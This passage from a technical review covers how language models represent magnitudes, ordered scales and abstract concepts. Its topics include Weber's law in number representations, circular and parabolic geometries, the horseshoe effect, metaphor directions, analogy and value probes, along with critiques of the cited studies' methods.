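*A*ⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token *j*. Attention was slightly more focused for concrete words than for abstract ones. The correlation between concreteness and entropy averaged −0.12 in the smaller text-only model and −0.16 in its vision counterpart, and −0.02 and −0.10 in the larger pair. Roy and colleagues call a test on two Qwen2 models a successful replication, but their paper's appendix reports no significant difference between the models. These results are weak evidence that images make a model's concreteness scale more humanlike.

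Concreteness seems to explain much of the general resemblance between people and models, with or without images. Ghosh and Jiang cite research that found it substantially drives the agreement between the two. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) found a related pattern in brain data from seven people. In a set of interpretable word properties, the ten most concrete shared more brain-related information with LLaMA 2 7B than the ten most abstract, both across the whole brain and in three of four language regions.

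A model can therefore resemble people overall mainly because both separate objects from ideas. That resemblance is weak evidence that the model arranges justice, kindness and freedom as people do.

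## How finely models distinguish points on a scale

Two models can rank words in the same order but space them very differently. Small differences between concepts are harder to detect where a model places the concepts close together, as it may at the abstract end of the concreteness scale. A concept's position can also change with the surrounding text, which limits how precise any single position can be.

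The slope *k* of the comparison curve measures sensitivity near one concept, but using the curve means assuming that *k* is the same for every reference. Human sensitivity to physical quantities usually follows a different rule.

### Weber's law

People can tell a 100-gram weight from a 120-gram one more easily than a 1,000-gram weight from a 1,020-gram one, although the difference is 20 grams both times. According to Weber's law, which dates from 1834, the smallest difference that a person can reliably notice is proportional to the starting amount:

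Δ*S* / *S* = *w*

The Weber fraction, *w*, is the smallest noticeable difference, Δ*S*, divided by the starting amount, *S*. A difference often counts as noticeable if people judge it correctly 75 per cent of the time when guessing would score 50. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 dots from 12, or 100 from 120.

A logarithmic scale explains this pattern. On an ordinary number line, 10 and 12 are 2 apart, while 100 and 120 are 20 apart. On a scale of natural logarithms, both pairs are ln 1.2 apart, or about 0.18. A system that spaces quantities logarithmically, with equal noise everywhere, will therefore obey Weber's law. In the comparison curve, the log-odds would become *k*(ln *s* − ln *r*). The curve would then be ten times shallower, in ordinary units, around a reference of 100 than around 10.

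### Logarithmic spacing inside models

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Cacioli put each quantity in five short sentences, averaged its activations across them, and measured how far apart each pair of averages was. Cacioli then checked whether this separation followed the difference between the two quantities or the difference between their logarithms.

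Logarithmic spacing predicted the actual distances better than even spacing did in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers in the second half of each model. Correlations between the logarithmic predictions and the actual distances ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, they were 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 96 cells amount to far fewer independent tests. Cacioli also acknowledges that any smooth compression of large values would produce similar correlations. For durations, a power law fitted better than a logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 layers. The number of digits is a less serious worry, because it explained 8 to 15 per cent of the variation in distances between numbers, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm of the number.

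The results for durations and distances are weaker evidence than those for numbers, because the phrases used different units. Seconds, minutes, hours and days each cover a different part of a logarithmic scale. A model that only grouped durations by unit and put the units in order would therefore appear to space them roughly logarithmically. Cacioli's check suggests that units matter a great deal, since equal quantities in different units had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit.

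Cacioli links the logarithmic spacing to how often numbers occur in text. Among six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number *n* was roughly proportional to *n*^−0.77. The theory of efficient coding predicts that a system with limited capacity will give common values more room than rare ones, and frequencies like these should produce nearly logarithmic spacing. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on text with different number frequencies.

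### Spacing and answers

The models' answers only partly matched this internal spacing. In the main task, Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this task and for comparisons of digits, durations and distances, where guessing would score 50%.

| Comparison | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
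| Numbers in different formats | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Numbers in digits | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Durations | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Distances | 49.7 | 50.0 |

In the main task, the ratio between two numbers predicted Llama's success better than the difference did, as Weber's law requires. Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. For Mistral, the difference was the better predictor, and the Weber fraction was 0.53. Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, which resembled Llama, with a Weber fraction of 0.18.

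Llama resembles people less than its Weber fraction of 0.20 suggests. If noise on a logarithmic scale caused its errors, that fraction would mean about 57 per cent correct when one number was 5 per cent larger than the other, and almost 100 per cent when it was three times as large. Llama actually scored 75 per cent on the close comparisons and 89 per cent on the easy ones, so many of its errors probably had another cause, such as misreading an expression.

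The form of the question probably caused Mistral's failure with digits. Mistral chose by position instead of size, and Cacioli concludes that its training left it without a working way to compare numbers. But both models scored above 97 per cent on the digit comparisons in a later experiment, so Mistral could evidently compare numbers.

Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, even though their internal spacing looked as orderly as it did for numbers. Cacioli treats this as evidence that orderly spacing doesn't guarantee competence. Mixed units are a simpler explanation, because comparing a year with 200 days requires a conversion as well as a sense of size. The research plan included a repeat with a single unit if the models treated units separately, but Cacioli did not run it.

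The version of Llama without instruction training spaced numbers just as logarithmically, but scored 50 per cent in the main task because it could not follow the instruction. Learning to predict text was therefore enough to produce the spacing, but the model needed further training to use that spacing to answer questions.

### Which layers affect the comparison

Cacioli then steered the models while they compared numbers, using a direction that predicted the logarithm of the number. (The study calls this activation patching.)

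In layer 5 of Llama, shifts along the number direction changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random shifts. In layer 23, where the spacing was most clearly logarithmic, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random shifts. The early layers therefore seem to matter more for the comparison, although the spacing looks more orderly in the late ones. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random shifts in layer 13 and 2.3 times in layer 22.

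One explanation is that the comparison is already finished by the late layers. Cacioli also suggests that those layers may use number in a way that shifts along a single line can't reveal. The direction itself is also uncertain, because the probe that supplied it had 4,096 values per activation and only 26 numbers to fit. It fitted perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have fitted equally well.

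So the layer that orders minerals most neatly by hardness may be a poor place to steer the concept of justice. A researcher who finds no effect there should also try earlier layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the scale.

### Noise and word frequency

Weber's law depends on noise as well as spacing. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much each number's activation varied across the same five sentences. In animals and people, variability typically grows in proportion to the quantity, but in the models it fell as the numbers got larger. Along Llama's number axis, variability was proportional to *n* to the power of −0.19, so at 1,000 it was about a quarter of what it was at 1.

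Cacioli concludes that models share the spacing of biological systems but lack their noise. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because there are two standard ways to produce Weber's law. One combines even spacing with noise that grows in proportion to the quantity, and the other combines logarithmic spacing with constant noise. A model with logarithmic spacing can therefore follow Weber's law even if its noise doesn't grow. After Cacioli corrected for differences between the sentences, the noise exponent over the whole activation was about −0.007, so the noise was nearly constant.

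Activations for numbers varied more when the number was a more common word, with a correlation of about 0.84 between variability and word frequency. This may be because common numbers appear in more kinds of sentence. Likewise, if activations for "justice" vary more from sentence to sentence than those for "probity", this may be because "justice" is a more common word, rather than because the model represents the hardness of justice less precisely.

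### What a Weber fraction for justice would require

"20 per cent more justice" has no fixed meaning because justice, unlike numbers, durations and distances, has no units or true zero. Rating justice on a scale doesn't solve this, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 3 is 50 per cent higher than a rating of 2. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, those ratings would be 2 and 1, and the difference would be 100 per cent.

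A researcher could instead measure only the physical side, by comparing justice with metals of known Vickers hardness and fitting the curve twice, once with the plain hardness values and once with their logarithms. The test would need several concepts at different positions on the scale, with closely spaced references around each, because Weber's law concerns how the smallest noticeable difference changes along the scale. If the curves were equally steep on a logarithmic scale, the model's sensitivity would follow the law for the references.

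Kindness also allows a different test, because some kind acts come in amounts. The researcher could ask whether giving £12 is kinder than giving £10, and whether giving £120 is kinder than giving £100. If the model answered both questions equally well, its judgements would depend on ratios. However, it might only be comparing the sums. To help detect this, the researcher could include cases where the smaller gift is plausibly kinder, such as £10 from a poor pensioner compared with £12 from a millionaire.

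### Why months form a circle

Spacing also affects the shape that a set of words makes in a model's vectors. The months of the year, for example, form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the circle to how often pairs of months occur near each other in text (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026).

Their theory concerns simple word vectors like GloVe's, which depend only on such counts. For each pair of words, they compare how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose the resulting score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and February score the same as November and December. The scores then form a table of 12 rows, each of which is the previous row shifted by one place.

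The principal components of the vectors are the patterns that multiplying by this table rescales but doesn't otherwise change. For a table with shifted rows, these patterns are waves that repeat around the year. The slowest waves usually have the largest weights, so the first two components are

PC1 = cos(2π*t*/12) and PC2 = sin(2π*t*/12)

where *t* is the number of the month. Because cos² + sin² = 1, the months lie on a circle. Faster waves appear in later components as ripples.

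Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape both in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a language model's activations. In the word vectors, the months still formed a circle even after the researchers deleted all the scores between pairs of months. Other words also follow the seasons. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the months' order. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including those among the chords in Bach's chorales.

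A concept's position on an abstract scale may not depend on sentences that compare it directly with anything. A model could learn where "mediocre" belongs from the words that usually appear around it, even if the word rarely appears near "excellent".

### Why a scale with two ends might form a parabola

A scale of quality runs from "worst" to "best" and doesn't wrap around. *Semantic Phonons* (Bongartz, 2026) proposes that the words on such a scale form a parabola. The idea comes from the physics of crystals, in which a phonon is a vibration that many atoms share. Bongartz treats the words from worst to best as a chain of atoms and the principal components as the chain's patterns of vibration.

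On a chain of length *L*, each pattern φ satisfies φ″ = −*q*²φ, where *q* sets how quickly the wave repeats. If the ends are free to move, the slope of the wave is zero at both. The solutions that meet this condition are cos(*n*π*x*/*L*), where *x* is the position on the chain and *n* is a whole number. The pattern for *n* = 0 is constant, and centring the data removes it. Writing θ for π*x*/*L*, the next two patterns are

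PC1 = cos θ and PC2 = cos 2θ

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, it follows that

PC2 = 2·PC1² − 1

which is a parabola once each component has been rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Five evenly spaced words would have these values:

| Word | Position on the chain | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| bad | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0 |
| okay | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| good | 0.75 | −0.71 | 0 |
| best | 1 | −1 | 1 |

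PC1 puts the words in order, while PC2 separates the middle from the two ends. The words are evenly spaced along the chain, but "worst" and "bad" differ by only 0.29 on PC1, compared with 0.71 for "bad" and "okay". Using PC1 values directly as positions would therefore make the ends look compressed. The angle θ = arccos(PC1) restores the even spacing, giving 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees.

Bongartz reports that words for quality and emotional valence fall on such a parabola in both GloVe and Gemma 2B, a small language model. Words for certainty did so in the first version of the work, and words for temperature did in the second.

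The fit had a lot of freedom, according to the details in the second version. Bongartz tried every pair among the leading components, rotated each pair to find the best parabola, chose the best of Gemma's 18 layers and let the procedure exclude up to 40 per cent of the words as outliers. Six components, for example, give 15 pairs and therefore 270 combinations of pair and layer for each set of words. Some of the parabolas were not in the first two components. Bongartz reports no comparison with lists of unordered words, so it is hard to know how often this search would find a parabola by chance.

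The words were also sometimes out of order along the curve. Bongartz attributes this to near-synonyms or to other properties that the words share, and notes that the parabola does not depend on the order. But the order of the words matters more than the shape of the curve for placing a concept on a scale.

The reason for free ends is also weak. Bongartz argues that meaning levels off towards the extremes because "terrible" seems closer to "bad" than to "decent". That would be true on any ordered scale, since "bad" lies between the other two.

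### The horseshoe objection

Statisticians knew about such curves long before language models. When things vary gradually along a line, principal components analysis and related methods often bend the line into an arch or horseshoe. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes this pattern in ecology, where samples taken along a simple gradient appear on a curve. One cause is that many measures of difference reach a maximum. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* explains that once two samples have no species in common, taking them from points further apart on the gradient does not increase the measured difference.

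Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found two horseshoes, one for each party, in the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They then showed mathematically why this happens. If members are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1, and their similarity falls exponentially with distance, the first two components are approximately

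PC1 ∝ sin(3.67(*x* − 0.5)) and PC2 ∝ cos(6.39(*x* − 0.5)) + constant

The free-ended chain gives the same formulas, apart from arbitrary signs, with 3.14 and 6.28 in place of 3.67 and 6.39. The politicians' votes produce almost the same picture as the vibrating atoms. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) discusses a related effect called phantom oscillations, in which principal components look like waves even though nothing in the data oscillates.

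With free ends, the second wave repeats exactly twice as fast as the first, which makes the curve a parabola. The waves don't have this ratio with exponential similarity, so Diaconis and colleagues stress that the second component is not a quadratic function of the first. In their formula, the first component also turns back slightly near the ends, so something at the very end of the line scores the same as something 14 per cent of the way in. Similarly, in the votes, the most extreme members were slightly closer to the centre than the tips of the curve. Ranking words by PC1 could therefore put "excellent" beyond "best" even if the model had them in the right order.

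In the second version, Bongartz accepts that free ends are only a limiting case, which applies when similarity falls very slowly with distance. Karkada and colleagues had already derived the more general curve for historical years, using the same exponential rule as Diaconis and colleagues.

### What remains after the objection

The horseshoe objection removes the support for a special connection with crystals, but it doesn't count against the order itself. Such a curve normally appears because neighbouring items are more alike than distant ones. If words from worst to best do form this curve in the leading components, the model's vectors contain a graded order and not just two clusters of good and bad words. The curve would not show that the ends are "free" or that the model uses the order.

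The objection applies less to the theory of Karkada and colleagues because it uses the same mathematics to make predictions from text. Counts of how often words occur together show how quickly similarity falls with distance, and this rate determines the waves in advance. A researcher could make the same kind of prediction for words that describe quality, examine only the predicted components, and include unordered words as a control. A match would then be much harder to dismiss as the result of a flexible search.

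These analyses often use averages, which don't show whether individual uses of a word follow the curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) warns that the averages for each point on a scale can lie near a line while individual activations are widely scattered around it. The average vectors for "bad", "okay" and "good" might therefore form a neat curve even if the individual activations for these words overlap a great deal.

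*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along the curve for concepts such as temperature and colour changed models' descriptions smoothly and predictably. This is evidence that the models use the curve, because an artifact of the analysis would not have this effect. Temperature and colour are physical properties, however, so abstract concepts such as kindness or justice would need to be tested separately.

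A prompt can also impose an order on concepts. *Context Is King* (2026) gave eight models a new circular order for familiar concepts, and the models' activations rearranged to match it. Models whose activations formed a clearer circle were also better at identifying which items were neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.83. If a prompt lists ten minerals from soft to hard before asking about justice, the resulting scale may therefore come partly from the prompt. Comparing justice with one mineral at a time reduces this risk.

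### How context moves a concept

Even without a new order in the prompt, context changes where a word's activation lies. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these movements in 23 models with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or place in general knowledge. They then subtracted the neutral activation from each of the others:

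displacement = activation in context − activation in the neutral prompt

A context moved different words in different ways, so their relative positions changed. In the four models for which the study gives details, the largest single component accounted for between 7 and 15 per cent of the variation in the directions of movement.

Concrete words moved in directions closer to the average, while abstract words moved in more varied directions. The correlations between concreteness and distance from the average direction ranged from −0.21 to −0.41. How far a word moved had little to do with its concreteness, with correlations from −0.13 to 0.22 that were negative a quarter of the way through the models and positive three quarters of the way through.

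How far a word moved depended more on how crowded its neighbourhood was, measured by the word's average similarity to other words in an older set of word vectors. Words in crowded neighbourhoods moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32.

Hu and colleagues suggest that abstract words move less predictably because they lack strong links to perception. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it. They chose the words so that concreteness and crowding were unrelated, but did not do the same for frequency or number of senses. Abstract words with many senses might move in varied directions because each prompt brings out a different sense. Even at the strongest correlation, −0.41, concreteness accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the words' ranks.

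The movements are still more than noise. The pattern of movements in one Qwen model predicted how other words would move in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models better than a shuffled pattern did. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) also found that lists of words illustrating the same concept displaced activations in similar directions, even when the lists shared no words.

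Uneven movement can change the order of two concepts. In the earlier invented example of projection, justice was at (3, 3) and kindness at (2, 0.5), which put them at 0.72 and 0.20 on the axis from soft to hard. If a prompt about feelings moves justice by (−1, −1) and kindness by (1, 1), and the axis stays the same, justice falls to 0.44 and kindness rises to 0.48, making kindness the harder of the two.

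Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring the minerals in the same contexts and subtracting their average movement from each word's position. Because concrete words tend to move in similar directions, this should keep the minerals' positions fairly steady. It would work less well for justice and kindness, whose movements are likely to differ more from the average. It would therefore be safer to rank two concepts only if their order holds in most contexts.

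## Whether physical and abstract scales share structure inside a model

When a model calls a decision "big" or justice "hard", it may be using the same information it uses for large objects and hard materials, or only a second sense of the word. The metaphor test could not settle this, because GPT-4o could have matched bigger ideas with bigger objects in either case. Several recent studies have looked for the answer in models' vectors, using size, temperature and human values, but none tested hardness.

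### Three explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that physical and abstract scales share one direction in the model. If so, the step from "small" to "large" would be parallel to the step from "minor" to "significant", and a probe trained on physical objects would also work on abstract concepts.

Objects and ideas could instead have separate directions but the same internal arrangement. In an invented example, "small", "medium-sized" and "large" are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 1), while "minor", "middling" and "significant" are at (10, 0), (10, 1) and (9, 3). The steps up in size are (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the steps up in importance are (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The importance words form the same shape as the size words, turned by 90 degrees. Each step in size is therefore at right angles to its counterpart in importance, but the angle between the first and second steps is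 about 27 degrees in both lists. A model could compare the lists by applying that rotation. A probe that used the direction from "small" to "large" would fail on importance, because it would give "minor" and "significant" the same score.

The last explanation is word association, in which the model has no scale for ideas and only repeats phrases such as "big decision".

| Explanation | Corresponding steps | Pattern of steps within each list | Effect on ideas of a push towards "large" |
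|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Nearly parallel | The same | Makes them more important |
| Separate directions, same arrangement | Possibly at right angles | The same | Little or none |
| Word association | No consistent relation | Not necessarily the same | Hard to predict |

Word association is harder to distinguish from a shared arrangement than the table suggests, because patterns in text can also produce an orderly arrangement, as they do for the months of the year. A good test should therefore include pairs of words that rarely occur together.

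### Matching the steps in two lists

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared nine words for size with nine for importance. The pairs were microscopic/trivial, tiny/negligible, small/minor, medium-sized/middling, sizable/noteworthy, large/significant, huge/important, enormous/crucial, and colossal/momentous.

For each word, a Gemini model wrote some short texts that included the concept and others that left it out. The texts used every word literally and avoided phrases that mixed the two lists. The researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 2B and subtracted the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

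The researchers then calculated the step between every two words in a list, which gave 36 steps for size and 36 for importance. Within each list, they measured the distance between every two steps:

distance = 1 − cos(step 1, step 2)

Their alignment measure is the rank correlation between the 630 distances for size and the 630 for importance. Because it never compares a size vector directly with an importance vector, it can detect a shared arrangement even if the directions differ. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of the words and recalculated it.

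The first test of the method compared 18 descriptions of water, from hail and ice to boiling water and steam, with temperatures in degrees Celsius. The texts about water gave no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures did not mention water. In layer 10, the correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for shuffled pairings. The shuffled average is above zero because two steps that share a word resemble each other in any arrangement. Corresponding steps had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07, so they were almost at right angles. In a sparse autoencoder, none of the 20 strongest features for boiling water were among the 20 strongest for 100 °C.

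Size and importance also matched better than chance in all four layers tested, in Gemma and in two larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3 32B. So did words for war and argument, such as "attack" and "criticise". The match between food and ideas was weaker. In layer 10 of Gemma, it was no longer significant without one pair, "swallow" and "accept".

Language models also represent numbers along largely separate directions in different tasks, while keeping them in a similar arrangement. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about counting, comparison, arithmetic and other tasks. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20 per cent of the variation in another. But after being rotated, shifted and rescaled, the representations from one task matched those from another far better than shuffled ones did.

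### How much the match shows

Cowley and colleagues describe the corresponding steps as pointing in almost unrelated directions. That description fits temperature better than size and importance, whose steps had average cosine similarities of 0.18 to 0.25, depending on the layer. Only 5 per cent of shuffled pairings exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.09 to 0.12. If each step consisted of a component common to both lists plus unrelated components, a similarity of 0.23 would mean that the common component was nearly half as long as the step. Size and importance may therefore share a modest directional component as well as an arrangement, though that component could represent intensity in general.

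A more serious problem is that both lists are ordered. Words on an ordered scale tend to lie along a simple curve, so two unrelated scales could have similar arrangements. Shuffling the words destroys their order, so it can't rule this out. A better control would compare size with another ordered scale, such as cold to hot, but the study reports no such comparison.

Another of its results makes this concern more credible. When the researchers compared the positions of the words in Gemma instead of the steps between them, they found matches for the ordered cases (temperature, and size and importance) but not for the unordered ones (war and argument, and food and ideas).

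The measure also can't show which ends of two scales correspond. Reversing the importance list would pair "microscopic" with "momentous" and reverse the direction of every step, but the angle between any two steps would stay the same. The correlation would therefore be just as high if the words were symmetrically arranged. Only the positive similarities between corresponding steps show that large goes with important.

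Order can't explain the match between war and argument, but grammar might contribute to it. The list pairs verbs with verbs ("defend" with "justify") and nouns with nouns ("weapon" with "evidence"), while shuffling can pair verbs with nouns. The effect may be small, because each vector averages whole passages rather than single words. Shuffling nouns only with nouns and verbs only with verbs would test whether grammar contributes.

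The method also has limited statistical power. The researchers compared professions by matching roles in one with roles in another, such as six roles in medicine, including doctor and patient, with six in law. The correlation for medicine and law was 0.84, but about 15 per cent of shuffled pairings produced one at least as high. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions did better than chance. For size and importance, the match in layers 10 and 15 of Gemma remained significant after the researchers removed the pair with the weakest vectors, but not after they removed the weakest two.

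The study used steering only to check that each vector represented its concept. Another model scored the steered output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept while remaining fluent and relevant. Most vectors for the metaphors worked well, but those for Celsius temperatures averaged no more than 0.5. The researchers did not test whether steering the representation of a decision from "tiny" towards "huge" makes the model call the decision more important, and they acknowledge that it is still an open question whether models use the alignment.

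### Warm coffee and warm welcomes

Models also distinguish the physical sense of an adjective from its figurative one. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) examines phrases such as "warm coffee" and "warm welcome" from eight domains, including temperature, texture and strength. In each model, the researchers searched for a small set of directions that would change whether it labelled a phrase literal or metaphorical.

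In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learned from all eight domains worked better than directions learned from one. For texture, they changed 71 per cent of answers as intended, compared with 34 per cent for single-domain directions. The eight-domain directions had more training data, but in Gemma 2 9B they did at least as well in six of the eight domains even when both kinds had the same amount. Steering also changed Llama's definition of "icy" in "icy pavement" from extremely cold and slippery to extremely cold and unfriendly.

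*Contrastive Projection* (2026) describes a more local direction, which separates literal from figurative uses of "cold" in Phi-2, a small model. Adding this direction to a sentence about a sharp tone or a heavy mood produced text about temperature, not about sharpness or weight. The two results are compatible, because a model could have both a general signal for metaphor, useful for labelling phrases, and separate directions for the senses of each word.

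If a model treats "hard" the way it treats "cold", it could call justice hard using only the word's figurative sense. Neither study tested whether degrees of figurative warmth or hardness follow the physical scale.

### The parallelogram model of analogy

The idea of a shared direction has a long history in research on analogy. In 1973, David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people solve "A is to B as C is to D" by finding

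D = B − A + C

The four words then form a parallelogram, because the step from C to D is the same as the step from A to B. In the invented example, applying the rule to "small is to large as minor is to what?" gives (3, 1) − (0, 0) + (10, 0) = (13, 1). But "significant" is at (9, 3), so the rule can fail even when two lists have exactly the same shape.

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six models 846 unfinished analogies and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study. They recruited 390 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how similar the two relations in completed analogies were. Five of the six models scored higher on average than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. This advantage came mainly from people's less common answers, which were weaker, and it disappeared when the researchers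 compared only the most common answers.

The researchers tested the parallelogram using GloVe word vectors. The more closely a model's answers formed parallelograms relative to people's answers, the larger the model's advantage in the ratings. Across all answers, however, similarity to C alone predicted what both people and models produced better than the parallelogram did. The parallelogram therefore describes good analogies better than it describes how people or models find them.

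When the researchers measured the parallelogram in the vectors of four open models, it predicted people's ratings much less well than it did in GloVe (standardised coefficients of 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.19). A model can evidently give answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe without having a clear one in its own activations.

In analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", choosing the word most similar to C often gives the right answer, which suggests that association could explain many of the models' answers. If a model completes "soft is to hard as kindness is to..." with "justice", it may only have chosen a virtue close to kindness. Reversing the first pair to "hard is to soft" would help test this, since a model that uses the relation should not give the same answer to both prompts.

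Association is unlikely to explain all analogies. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models recognised analogous stories better when the stories' vectors were more closely aligned, even though the stories shared few words. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests how a model could use such an alignment. In networks trained on artificial data, analogy involved aligning the geometry of two domains and then applying a mapping from one to the other.

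### Which relations have a stable representation

A model might need to represent a relation such as "opposite of" or "next after" in the same way for minerals and virtues to apply it to both. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in two Llama 3.1 models. They gave the models examples of several relations in different formats, including multiple choice and open questions in two languages. For each attention head, they measured how closely the similarity between its outputs matched whether the prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They then added together the outputs of the three best heads to get what they call a concept vector.

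The best head scored 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation, where 1 would be a perfect match. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. The larger model still correctly answered 98 per cent of questions about what comes before or after an item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week. Its accuracy at continuing letter sequences was much lower, falling from 35 per cent with the normal alphabet to zero with heavily shuffled ones.

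The low score for "next" may be partly due to the choice of tasks. In one task, the model had to give the day that follows Monday, and in another, the letter that came after an asterisk in a string of symbols. These are arguably different relations with the same name. The researchers also note that their linear methods could have missed a more complex representation.

These results give some support for an axis between opposites such as "hard" and "soft", but less for the order of points along it. A model could list the Mohs minerals in order without a general representation of "next hardest" that it could also apply to virtues.

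Even a stable representation may not be what produces a model's answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a follow-up with seven relations and four models, compared the attention heads that best represented relations across formats with the heads that most affected answers. The top 20 of each kind shared at most four heads.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 70B with both kinds of vector after giving it a mixture of antonyms and French translations, followed by the word "salty". Concept vectors for the antonym relation raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format they came from. A vector from the heads that most affected answers raised it by 56 points when taken from English open questions, but when taken from multiple-choice questions, it mainly made the model more likely to write an opening bracket. A probe might likewise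 find a representation of hardness shared by stones and virtues that has little effect on what the model says about either.

*Beyond the Readout* found a middle case for arithmetic.

In a 2026 study, a model used a shared representation to add and subtract numbers in both text and images. Copying the representation directly from one task to another recovered only 45.5 per cent of its effect on average, because its coordinates differed between tasks.

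### From abstract values to concrete decisions

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested whether a model's representation of an abstract concept extends to concrete situations. They studied ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they trained a linear probe on passages that discussed it in general terms and on unrelated passages. GPT-4o had scored every word in these passages from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value.

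The researchers then applied the probes to descriptions of events and to reasoning about decisions. One description, in which children find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, illustrates curiosity without using the word. In all six models, probes generally responded more strongly to text about their own value than to text about the others, which is hard to explain by the value's name alone.

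In the steering tests, the researchers pushed activations along a probe's direction while the model read a text. For example, pushing towards equality made Qwen3 8B more likely to judge an event relevant to equality and to choose the option associated with it, and pushing the other way had the opposite effect. The same pushes did not change the model's judgements of abstract passages about equality.

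Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that the model already judged nearly every abstract passage clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, which left little room for change. They had removed such clear cases from the tests on events and decisions. Using equally ambiguous passages in all three tests would show whether the difference is real.

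*BACH-V* is the best evidence here that an abstract representation can affect concrete choices, but it doesn't directly support comparing abstract concepts with physical things. Deciphering a diary is an example of curiosity, but a physical comparison might pair justice with a diamond, which isn't an example of justice. The probes also learned how relevant a text is to a value, not how much of the value something has. A hardness probe trained this way might respond as strongly to "talc is extremely soft" as to "diamond is extremely hard", because both sentences are about hardness.

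### What a physical comparison can support

Suppose a model consistently places justice above kindness in hardness, and between apatite and quartz, even after controls for stock phrases and pleasantness. The results for size and temperature suggest that the model could plausibly relate an order among ideas to an order among materials, but they are not good evidence that it represents justice and quartz on a single internal scale of hardness.

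The order of justice and kindness is also a safer inference than their positions among the minerals. In the invented example, adding the same amount to all three importance vectors, or doubling them, would leave every angle between steps unchanged. Matching arrangements can therefore suggest that "crucial" is to "minor" roughly as "enormous" is to "small", but not whether a crucial decision is as big as a house or a planet, or which mineral is as hard as justice. The model has to pair points on the two scales when it answers, and the pairing may change with the prompt.

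An intervention could distinguish the explanations more directly. A researcher could find a direction from soft to hard minerals, add it to the activation for "justice", and check whether the model then matches justice with harder materials. If it does, and adding random vectors of the same size does not have this effect, the model probably uses a shared direction. If the mineral direction works only after applying a rotation learned from other pairs, such as soft and hard minerals matched with lenient and strict rules, the two scales more likely have separate directions and a common arrangement. If neither the original nor the rotated direction works, even though the original changes the model's answers about minerals, association remains a possible explanation.
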